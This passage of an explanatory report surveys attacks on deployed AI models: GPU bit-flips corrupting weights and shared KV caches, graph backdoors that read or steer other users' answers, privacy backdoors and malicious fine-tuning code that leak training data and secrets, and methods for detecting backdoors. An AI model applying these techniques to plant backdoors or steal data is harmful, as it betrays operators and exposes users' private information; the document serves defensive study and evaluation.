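| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

Each layer of a model adds up many products of weights and signals. If most of the products are smaller than 1, the product from a weight of 32,768 can be so much larger than the others that later layers receive almost no useful information about the input. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5005 has practically no effect.

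### Results on real GPUs

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar searched four banks (sections of memory) on each of three GPUs, taking about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an A6000 and none on an A100 server GPU or a laptop RTX 3080. They used four of the flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, making 50 attempts per model so that each flip hit different weights.

Two of the four flips landed on the highest exponent bit. The models' original accuracy ranged from 57 to 80 per cent, and in the worst attempt for each model, these flips cut it to about 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips landed in the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack required the attacker and the victim to share a GPU with error correction switched off.

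Checking the weights in memory would expose this damage, but *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can leave the weights unchanged. On the same type of GPU, again without error correction, the researchers used bit flips to corrupt page tables, which record the parts of memory each program can use. This gave an ordinary program read and write access to the whole GPU memory. They then changed one instruction in a mathematics library that the models relied on. The same five classifiers fell from 57–80 per cent accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, although every weight was still correct. Running times changed by less than 7 per cent, so users would probably not have noticed a delay.

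GPUBreach also gained full control of the host computer, even with the standard hardware protection that limits which host memory a GPU can reach. An operator therefore cannot assume that only administrators can get the kind of privileged access Eclypsium describes.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the GPUHammer study. The attack produced none on the GPUs the researchers tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM, common in data centres), GDDR6X memory or newer GDDR6 memory, though a different attack might still work on those.

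### Damage and forced outputs

The classifiers in all these experiments became useless. A grid operator would soon notice a demand forecaster that failed this badly. A forced output, such as a forecast 30 per cent too low on one day, requires much more control.

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) sought this kind of control over language models. They looked for fewer than 50 bits that could be flipped to make a model give a chosen false answer to a selected question while leaving its other answers largely intact. In one example, the model named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. They assumed the attacker knew all the weights and could flip whichever bits the search identified. They also noted that 8-bit integer weights are harder to attack, because a flip cannot push them outside a fixed range.

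In real memory, an attacker can flip only some of the bits. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable. If a model's position in memory were random, an attacker would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being able to flip one particular bit, and a 1 in 4 million chance of being able to flip two particular bits. Attackers can improve these odds by influencing where the system places the model. But the vulnerable cells differ even between chips of the same type, so a set of flips that works on one machine may be impossible on another.

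Hammering also flips bits that the attacker did not select. A single unplanned flip in an exponent can ruin a model's ordinary answers, and several flips with smaller effects can weaken the backdoor. Simulations that change only the selected bits omit these extra flips, so they can make an attack look more precise than it would be in practice.

ROBBIN accounts for all the flips that a particular chip produces, including the unwanted ones. Roy and colleagues tested it on three chips of DDR4, a common type of main computer memory. The altered image classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label for close to 90 per cent of inputs with the trigger and remained over 83 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs. This is good evidence that bit flips can plant a backdoor in a running model. But the models were small networks that sort images into ten categories, and the attacker had to know the weights,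 share the machine and examine its memory in advance. None of these studies has shown the same precision for a large language model on a GPU.

### Errors in shared temporary memory

A language-model server also keeps temporary data in GPU memory. As the model processes a text, the server stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it does not have to recalculate them. Many requests start with the same text, such as a system prompt. vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores the results for this text once and reuses them for every request that starts with it. A single error in the shared copy can therefore affect many users.

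Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, changed one bit at a time in such a copy and compared the answers before and after. They ran 2,400 trials with an 8-billion-parameter model. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1 per cent of trials produced gibberish. The most common result across all trials was a fluent but different answer to some requests, and in one case "Helium" became "Oxygen". Users would struggle to notice such a change without the original answer to compare.

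Only requests with the same beginning were affected, and the damage did not fade over 24,000 later requests in tests of two models. It would last until the server discarded the cached data. Checking the weights would not reveal the damage, because they had not changed.

Yamamoto and Matsuura made these changes with software, and nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can hit a chosen part of this cache. The researchers also did not control the content of the wrong answers. If a water company's staff all use an assistant with the same system prompt, the immediate concern would be plausible errors in many answers at once.

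### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help the hardware find and repair errors. The GPUThor researchers inferred that their A6000 uses one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data, with these results:

| Flips in the same 16 bytes | Response of the hardware | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error | The calculation continues normally |
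| Two | Detects the error but cannot correct it | The GPU stops within about 10 milliseconds and needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake the error for a single flip | Wrong data can remain in use without warning |

ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the A6000's memory, and in the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Partly for these reasons, some operators leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered the A6000 or the similar A4000 with ECC disabled by default.

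GPUThor showed that ECC, the main defence NVIDIA recommends against Rowhammer, is not enough, although it would have corrected all eight flips in the GPUHammer study. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of an A6000. They could crash the GPU about once an hour. If each reset took 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, the machine would be unavailable for almost a quarter of the time. They also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on, after about four days of preparation.

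ECC is still worth having, since it repairs single flips and turns most double flips into visible failures. But an operator that relies on a model needs another way to work while the GPU restarts after such a failure. A sudden rise in the count of corrected errors may also indicate hammering, but on the GPUs in the GPUThor study, the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Defences in main computer memory have similar limits. Guo and colleagues cite earlier attacks that got past both error correction and the extra refreshing of at-risk rows in DDR4 memory, and a later attack that reliably flipped bits in the newer DDR5.

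### Isolation of tenants

A Rowhammer attack on another customer's model works only if both customers' data is in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues explain in GPUHammer that two NVIDIA features should prevent this. Multi-Instance GPU divides the memory between users, and confidential computing gives one or more whole GPUs to a single customer. GPUBreach lists the effect of both features on its own attack as unknown.

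Exclusive use of a GPU usually costs more than sharing one, and it does not protect against the customer's own software. GPUBreach starts from an ordinary program with access to the GPU, so it also threatens a workstation with a single user. A malicious library update, such as the infected Ultralytics releases of 2024, could put a hostile program even on a utility's own server, so the utility has to restrict which programs can use the GPU.

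### Repeated checks

An operator can limit how long a change to a running model goes unnoticed by checking the model again after it loads. If a grid operator's forecaster runs once an hour, the operator could hash the weights in GPU memory before every forecast and compare the result with the approved value. A busy chatbot would probably need a longer interval between checks. With a check every ten minutes, users could receive answers from an altered model for up to ten minutes, or five on average if the change came at a random time.

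Yamamoto and Matsuura tested protecting the shared cache with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The server recalculates the checksum before each batch uses the cached results. This detects any single-bit change and limits the damage to one batch, with negligible loss of speed.

A check protects only the data it covers. Hashing the weights would miss both the altered library instruction in GPUBreach and errors in the cache. The checking program also has to be trustworthy, and an attacker who controls the host's operating system may be able to interfere with it.

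### Authentication during inference

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that builds the checking into the processor. It protects weights, the KV cache and activations, which are the intermediate signals passed between a model's layers. The design assumes that an attacker can change anything in memory outside the chip or on its way to the chip, and it trusts only the chip and the tools that prepare the model.

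SILK is for models whose numbers have been rounded to a few bits. During the rounding, a trusted program adjusts the last bits of the weights to contain check values made with a secret key. A circuit on the chip verifies each small unit of data as it arrives. Calculation can begin after a preliminary check, but the results cannot leave the chip until the full check succeeds. If that check fails, the chip discards them. The calculated chance of accepting forged weights is below 1 in 10³⁶, even after 64 attempts.

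SILK added only 0.41 per cent to the running time when reading the weights of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 1.95 per cent for a more conventional design that stores its checks separately. Perplexity increased by less than 0.4 per cent on average, so the models predicted text almost as well as before. SILK's checking circuit was 28 per cent larger than the conventional design's.

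These figures come from a simulated circuit, and operators cannot add SILK to existing GPUs. SILK authenticates the model's data but not the program instructions that GPUBreach altered. Qi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, denial of service and authorised malicious models from its scope. SILK would therefore accept a backdoor already in the approved weights, as a hash or signature check would.

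## How can a tampered model steal data or control other users' answers?

Most backdoors change only the answer to the request that contains the trigger, but some affect people who never send a trigger. Attackers can use these for inference theft, to access other users' questions and answers, or to steal an organisation's private training records. The attacker doesn't have to break into the server, because the victim installs the tampered model voluntarily.

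### Why servers process requests together

Batching saves time because a GPU must fetch the model's weights from its memory before calculating, and one fetch can serve many requests. If fetching the weights took 20 milliseconds and each request added 1 millisecond of calculation, 16 requests would take 336 milliseconds if processed separately and 36 milliseconds as one batch.

We can think of the batch as a table X with one row per user. An ordinary layer multiplies it by the weights W to give Y = XW, so row i of Y depends only on row i of X. Across the whole model, each user's output should likewise depend only on that user's input, a property computer scientists call non-interference. The GPU's memory does not enforce this, because all the rows belong to the same program, which can read and write any of them. Isolation within a batch therefore depends on the operations in the graph.

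Batching can also change an answer without leaking anything. *MarginGate* (2026) explains that the size of a batch can cause the same kind of rounding differences as a change of processor, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely next words. This effect comes from the shape of the batch, not from what other users wrote. An operator therefore can't test isolation just by sending a request alone and then in a batch, because the answers may differ even when the requests are properly isolated.

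### A graph that mixes users' data

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* how an attacker could deliberately break isolation. Earlier work had found accidental leaks in some mixture-of-experts models, which divide text among several specialised parts, but those leaks were inefficient and limited to that design. The deliberate attack works on other kinds of model and needs only a small change to the computational graph.

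The attacker in this study changes the graph before the operator deploys the model, and could be a supplier, an insider or the hosting company. The server, the batching software and the compiler all work correctly. Later, the attacker sends a request like any other user, and a trigger in it activates the backdoor. The researchers describe three attacks on the other people in the batch:

| Attack | Changes another user's answer | Reveals another user's answer | Reveals another user's question | Success once activated |
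|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | No | Yes | No | Every time, by design |
| Replacing | Yes | No | No | Every time, by design |
| Steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3–100 per cent, depending on the setting |

Reading and replacing always work because the altered graph puts one user's results in place of another's, so Küchler and colleagues ran no success-rate experiments on them. Steering is less certain to work. It shifts the model's internal signals to move the answer in a direction the attacker has chosen, for example towards repeating the user's question.

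The researchers tested steering on Gemma-2B-IT, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct and Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to make the models repeat the question, refuse the request or threaten to report the user to a security team. Success rates ranged from 3 to 100 per cent across all settings. The best setting for each combination of model and aim succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time. These best results are more relevant because an attacker could try the settings on a private copy and keep the one that worked best.

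The measure of success was crude, since any answer containing the word "sorry" counted as a refusal. The unaltered Qwen model already used that word in 29 per cent of cases. But the unaltered models almost never threatened to report anyone, while the altered models did so at least 99 per cent of the time with the best settings.

The main limit on all three attacks is that the attacker does not choose whose requests share the batch. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day in random batches of 16. The attacker's request shares its batch with 15 others, so the chance that one particular request is among them is about 1 in 6,700. The batch will almost certainly include somebody else's request, which is enough for an attacker who wants to eavesdrop on strangers or send them to a fraudulent website. If only a utility's staff used the server, an outsider would first need an account, but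 the other requests in each batch would then come from the utility.

Küchler and colleagues expect the main danger to come from third parties who convert models to other formats or publish fine-tuned versions. Few customers would find the change by hand. In Gemma, the reading and replacing attacks together added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. The researchers add that the attack may get around encrypted computation and trusted execution environments when several parties share a batch, because the leak is part of the calculation that these systems protect.

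### Proving that users stay separate

The same team built the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that examines a model's graph before anyone deploys it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator fixes the batch size and all other input sizes, and identifies which part of the input belongs to each user.
2. The checker labels every input value with its user's number. The weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
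3. The checker goes through the graph one operation at a time. It works out the label of each result from the labels of all the values that could have influenced it.
4. It compares the labels on each user's output with that user's number. If it finds any other label, the model fails.

A complete label would list every user who had influenced a value, which would take a lot of memory for a large batch. The checker only needs to know whether more than one user was involved, so it keeps the lowest and highest user numbers. When an operation combines two values with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets the label

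(min(a, c), max(b, d))

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it meets unchanged.

For example, two users send the numbers 3 and 5 to a model that multiplies each by a weight of 2. In an altered version, user 1 is the attacker, and the model has a switch s that is normally 0. When user 1 sends the trigger, s becomes 1 and the model adds user 2's result to user 1's.

| Output | Calculation | Value | Label | Verdict |
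|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1, original model | 3 × 2 | 6 | (1,1) | Pass |
| User 2, original model | 5 × 2 | 10 | (2,2) | Pass |
| User 1, altered model | 3 × 2 + s × (5 × 2) | 6 if s = 0, 16 if s = 1 | (1,2) | Fail |

The altered model fails the check even while s is 0 and all its answers are correct. The checker follows every path that data could take through the graph, so it can find an inactive backdoor without knowing the trigger. No later operation can hide the mixing, because the lower number in a label can only fall and the higher one can only rise. For the same reason, the checker would also reject a harmless graph that added another user's number and then subtracted it.

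Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 Hugging Face repositories. It proved isolation for 361 files (21 per cent) and found leaks in 269 (16 per cent). The results for the other 1,050 were inconclusive, so those files may be safe or unsafe. The checker could only give a result if a file was valid, had sizes that the researchers could fix throughout the graph, processed requests in batches and used only operations for which the checker had a rule. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server without a GPU, and the check only has to run once per model and set of sizes.

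Each proof covers only the input sizes that the researchers fixed. A graph can behave differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 16, or for a longer text, so an attacker could add a leak that exists only at one size. The operator has to check every size used in production. It might be practical to allow only a few sizes, check each one and pad shorter requests to fit.

The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that a malicious compiler adds afterwards, faults in the serving software or leaks through response times. The checker reads only the ONNX file format and cannot yet handle models whose graph changes as they run.

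### A leak that nobody planted

All 269 leaks came from the same operation, which rounds numbers to 8 bits. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, so the operation divides the range of the data into 255 equal steps:

step = (max − min) / 255

The leak arises because the operation uses the highest and lowest values across the whole batch. Suppose user 1's values run from −1 to 1. The range is 2 and the step is about 0.008. If user 2's request produces a value of 10, the range grows to 11 and the step to about 0.043 for everyone in the batch. A value of 0.28 in user 1's request would become 0.282 with the smaller step and 0.259 with the larger one. User 1 can therefore learn something about user 2's data from a small change in the answer to an identical request.

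In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) exploited this leak without tampering with a model. They recovered between 99.6 and 100 per cent of the tokens in another user's text and identified the exact image that another user had sent to a classifier. The attacker only had to share a batch with the victim and see the probability the model assigned to its most likely next token. Küchler and colleagues had thought in 2025 that the leak might be difficult to exploit.

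Those results come from favourable conditions. The batches contained two requests, and the researchers knew which model was running and how it rounded numbers. In a commercial service, larger batches, varied hardware and the effects that *MarginGate* describes would add noise. But Foerster and colleagues argue that larger batches would not remove the underlying weakness.

Four widely used programs can leak in this way:

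| Program | Rounding across the whole batch |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Default when it rounds to 8-bit floating-point numbers as it runs |
| ONNX Runtime | Default for rounding that adapts to the data |
| PyTorch | Default for rounding that adapts to the data |
| SGLang | Optional |

Calculating a separate step for each token prevents one user's values from affecting another's. Many language-model servers already do this because it is more accurate, and on modern GPUs it can also be faster. An operator who uses one of the settings in the table therefore gives up privacy, probably for no benefit.

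Users' data can also mix at points other than rounding. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, describes isolation inside the serving software as an open problem, partly because users also share cached results. The field still lacks a definition of isolation that does not depend on judging which content is sensitive. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes enforcing separation by tracking each user's data on the GPU.

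### Training records inside the weights

An attacker who reads other people's requests has to be connected while those people are using the model. Training data can leak much later, because training leaves lasting changes in the weights. For example, a water company might fine-tune a downloaded model on its maintenance records, using a computer with no network connection. But the company has to move the finished model off that computer to make use of it, and the weights may contain some of the records.

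Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can prepare a model's weights so that fine-tuning writes individual examples into them. Their method relies on a basic property of training. A simple unit in a network multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a number b. If a single example activates the unit, training changes these values by

Δw = −ηg × x and Δb = −ηg

Here g measures how strongly the unit's output affects the loss, and η is the size of the training step. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x, the original example. If x = (2, 5) and ηg = 0.3, then Δw is (−0.6, −1.5) and Δb is −0.3, and dividing gives (2, 5). The attacker supplied the original weights, so they can find Δw and Δb by subtraction.

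Normally, thousands of later training steps would blur this record. Feng and Tramèr designed "data traps" that shut off after capturing one example, so later steps don't alter it. In tests on a well-known image model and a well-known text model, they recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples. The images were grey but recognisable, and the best sentences were almost perfect.

The method reduced the models' accuracy, and a trap that failed to close could ruin the training run. The published results come from runs in which this did not happen. The attacker also had to see the final weights, although the researchers rebuilt an image from a very small network using fewer than 10,000 queries instead. Many developers save computing power by adjusting only a small set of extra weights, but the researchers left those methods for later work.

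In a newer attack on language models, the attacker only needs to be able to ask the finished model questions. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to reproduce their training questions in response to a secret instruction. After someone else fine-tuned the models, the same instruction made them reproduce questions from the new data. In a realistic test, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 private questions word for word. When they knew the questions' opening words, the figure rose to 94.9 per cent.

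Part of this leakage occurs without a backdoor, because language models memorise some of their training data. In one comparison, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model revealed 9.1 per cent of the questions, while the backdoored version revealed 39.6 per cent. The backdoored models did as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks, so a customer would have had no reason to choose a different model.

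### Was this person's record in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was used for training. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, knowing that a person's record was used would reveal their diagnosis. In *Privacy Backdoors* (not the Feng and Tramèr paper with the same main title), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned base models can increase this kind of leakage.

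*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes an attack that uses tampered training code to identify almost all the records a model was trained on. The attacker publishes the code, never sees the training and can only query the finished model. The code makes the model memorise extra, artificial examples, and the model's answers to these show which real records it learned from.

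The attack correctly identified more than 99 per cent of the training records on average, and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of records that were not in the training data. The model's accuracy on its normal task fell by less than 1 per cent on average.

A typical privacy audit queries the model with the real records and looks for signs of memorisation. The tampered models scored about the same as clean ones, because the stolen information was in their answers to artificial examples that only the attacker knew. A good audit score is therefore weak evidence of privacy if the training code came from an untrusted source.

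### Code that makes a model memorise secrets

Weights that an attacker prepares in advance are poor at capturing passwords and access keys, which look like random characters and may occur only once. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (April 2026) solved this problem by using malicious code instead of weights. By their count, nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require customers to run the publisher's own code.

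The malicious code runs during ordinary fine-tuning. It finds text that looks like a secret, makes the model memorise it, and links it to a query the attacker can send later. It also adds a check value so the attacker can tell a real secret from a false one the model has generated. The attacker needs no connection to the training computer.

In tests with programming, medical questions and email summaries, the researchers recovered over 98 per cent of the secrets exactly in the default set-up. The models lost at most 3 per cent of their performance on these tasks. The researchers had added artificial secrets to public datasets, where they made up about 0.37 per cent of the text. When the share rose to 0.68 per cent, recovery fell to 67 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 85 per cent for one with 8 billion. The code also identified about 99 per cent of the sensitive passages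 in real emails.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026), a study of compromised components, uses a more direct method. The attacker offers a convenient training tool that copies private images into part of the model's final layers and prevents training from changing those weights. The rest of the model adjusts to them during training. Anyone who knows where to look can later read the images from the published weights in less than a second.

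This route could matter for medical research centres that let visitors train models on confidential data but forbid them to take it away. Staff may inspect the files that leave the building without considering that a model's weights could contain patients' scans.

The recovered images were almost identical to the originals. At the default setting, a model could hold about 146 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the method is better suited to stealing a small sample than a whole database. The images also survived changes that developers often make before release. They stayed clear when the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits, lost some colour when 30 per cent of the weights were removed, and became noisy but recognisable after further fine-tuning.

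Kim and colleagues then gave the tool to 30 final-year software students and asked them to train a face-recognition model. Five tried to inspect the code, and one identified the malicious part with help from an AI code reviewer. The students had little experience of deep learning, so the result applies more to newcomers who reuse other people's code than to professional security staff.

### Protecting private training data

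The right defence depends on what the attacker supplied and what access the attacker has to the finished model.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Access needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Weights | The final weights, or queries for very small models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Queries |
| Chen and Pattabiraman | Training code | Queries |
| Li and colleagues | Model code | Queries |
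| Kim and colleagues | Training tool | The final weights |

Keeping the final weights private blocks attacks that require access to them, but not attacks that work through queries. A company that limits queries to its own staff is better protected than one that offers the model to the public.

Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let T be the training process. For any group S of possible models,

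P(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 4, one record can make a result at most about 55 times more likely, apart from δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000.

Developers have often accepted values above 8 because they assumed that real attacks would reveal much less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this assumption is unsafe if the base model comes from an untrusted source. Their backdoor concentrated the influence of a chosen record in a few weights, and the measured leakage came close to the limit.

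Li and colleagues recovered no secrets with ε = 4, but the noise also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also report a substantial loss of quality. If the attacker supplies code, that code can switch the protection off while it runs, so the guarantee holds only if the operator controls everything that runs during training.

Four scanning tools raised no alert about the malicious model code in the study by Li and colleagues, and none of 30 reviews by two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the theft. The researchers think a specialist who traced the flow of data by hand might find it. They recommend that operators refuse by default to run code supplied by a model's publisher, which is easier if they choose a model with a standard design. They also suggest monitoring how much each layer changes during training, since the attack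 affects some layers more than others. Training took 13.8 per cent longer with the malicious code, but a developer would need a reliable clean run to notice the difference.

Tests of the finished model are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues asked their models directly for training data, which exposed one version of the backdoor but missed another. Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse. The attack depends on a common setting that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, so training only on the answers should weaken it. This change often has no downside, because the model only needs to produce answers.

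Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reordering a model's weights to stop an attacker from recovering images hidden in them. A developer can rearrange the units in a layer, along with their connections, so that the model gives the same answers but the attacker no longer knows where to look. The researchers also consider statistical checks impractical because the tampered weights resembled normal ones, but in one of their three datasets the typical spread of the weights fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106. A defender with several clean models for comparison might notice that change.

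The most reliable way to protect passwords and keys is to remove them before training, because no code can make a model memorise text it never receives. A water company could search its maintenance records for credentials, replace them with placeholders, and change any password that had ever appeared there. Names, addresses and descriptions of faults are harder to remove without making the records useless, so the company has to decide whether the model needs those details.

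## Can inspection and testing reveal that a model has been tampered with?

Many of the tampered models described so far scored normally on ordinary benchmarks, so an operator has to look for other evidence of tampering and can use five kinds of inspection to do so. These do not replace malware scanners, which check whether a file can run harmful code, or the Batch Isolation Checker, which proves one property of a graph but does not search for backdoors in general.

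| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the answers | A way to send requests | Changes that affect common requests | Backdoors with rare triggers |
| Comparing with a trusted copy | The files of both models | Any later change to weights or graph | Tampering already in the trusted copy |
| Weight statistics | The weights, and usually some clean models of the same kind | Unusual patterns in the weights | Backdoors in large models, branches in the graph |
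| Reconstructing a trigger | The model files and computing time | Backdoors with a fixed trigger | Triggers that depend on meaning or context |
| Reading internal activity | Access to the signals inside the running model | The moment a backdoor activates | Backdoors that stay inactive |

### Tests of the answers

If a trigger occurs in a share p of requests, the chance that n random test requests include it at least once is

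1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An inspector who runs 10,000 tests has a 1 per cent chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million requests. The inspector would need about 3 million tests for a 95 per cent chance.

Tests work much better for changes without a trigger, provided the tests cover the behaviour that was changed. A short test using harmful requests would have exposed Prime Intellect's altered DeepSeek model at once.

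The trading company Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and invited people to find them as a public puzzle. Contestants had the complete weights and could also send the models requests, but *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the participant zxsimon, lists sending random requests among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

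### Comparison with a trusted copy

Comparing a model with its original weights and graph exposes the edits and added branches described earlier, but a difference does not prove tampering, because people often change models openly. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, points out that all of these differ from their originals, so a comparison cannot show whether the publisher also added a backdoor.

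### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was the longest public effort to find backdoors without a trusted copy of the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes its results. Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST and other partners tested them on mixtures of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added object detectors, game-playing agents, models that recognise malicious PDF files or network traffic and, in April 2024, large language models.

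Weight analysis, one of the two main methods, checks the parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models for which the team had clean and backdoored examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to an input that could cause them. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would push images into each class, then compares the sizes of those changes. If a tiny change makes the model classify almost any picture as a speed-limit sign, while every other class needs a large change, the speed-limit class is suspicious. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computation.

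The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a backdoor. A detector that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness, but the model has not been tampered with. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields, and adapting a good image method to text took considerable work.

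Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make the traditional methods obsolete. An image classifier has a limited list of classes to check, whereas a language model can produce any text, and its trigger can also be any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

### Scanning LoRA adapters

Weight analysis looks more promising for small add-on files. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts them:

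W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter contains only 48,000. People publish these adapters separately, and users add them to a model they already have. The adapter contains only the change, so an inspector does not have to search for faint signs of tampering among billions of original weights.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) used this property. The researchers calculated each adapter's singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly it changes the model in each of several independent directions. Entropy is one way to summarise them:

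H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

The entropy is 1.39 when four directions are equally strong, and 0.17 when one direction has 97 per cent of the total and the other three have 1 per cent each. The method flags adapters whose entropy and similar statistics differ from the normal pattern.

The test set contained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The method was 97 per cent accurate, with false alarms on under 2 per cent of clean adapters. The accuracy is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every adapter clean would have scored 80 per cent. If the accuracy and false-alarm figures both cover the whole test set, the method missed roughly 8 to 15 of the 100 poisoned adapters. The test covered only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

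CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so a buyer should ask for the method's detection and false-alarm rates on adapters that the company did not make.

Another recent method extracts part of the trigger from the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fixed a statistical rule and then applied it to backdoors built afterwards in two small language models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the rule ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The rule failed on models trained to resist it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

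### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Eleven days after the date of the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid searching every possible trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well and can be led to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
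2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores each fragment by its effect on the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and measures whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step for a fragment x is an average over several test questions of

γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model draws on the fragment when processing the question. It is low for a trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each term, and the fragment with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

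The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models | Found | Missed |
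|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (87.8 per cent) | 5 |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. Its detection rate varied between model families, from 4 of 6 tampered versions of a small Qwen model to all 12 of Phi-4-mini. Two other methods detected 92 and 33 per cent of the tampered Phi-4-mini versions, and the weaker one had to be given the planted behaviour in advance.

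These results make TrojAI's conclusion about language models look too pessimistic for simple backdoors, but they are weaker evidence about subtle ones. The researchers chose a measure of changed answers to suit each task, and an inspector who does not know the attacker's goal would have to guess which measure to use. A backdoor made by editing weights or adding a branch to the graph might also leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and calls it one component of a defence, not a "silver bullet". Because Microsoft sells security products and has an interest in the method's success, its list of limitations is more credible than its general claim that the scanner is effective.

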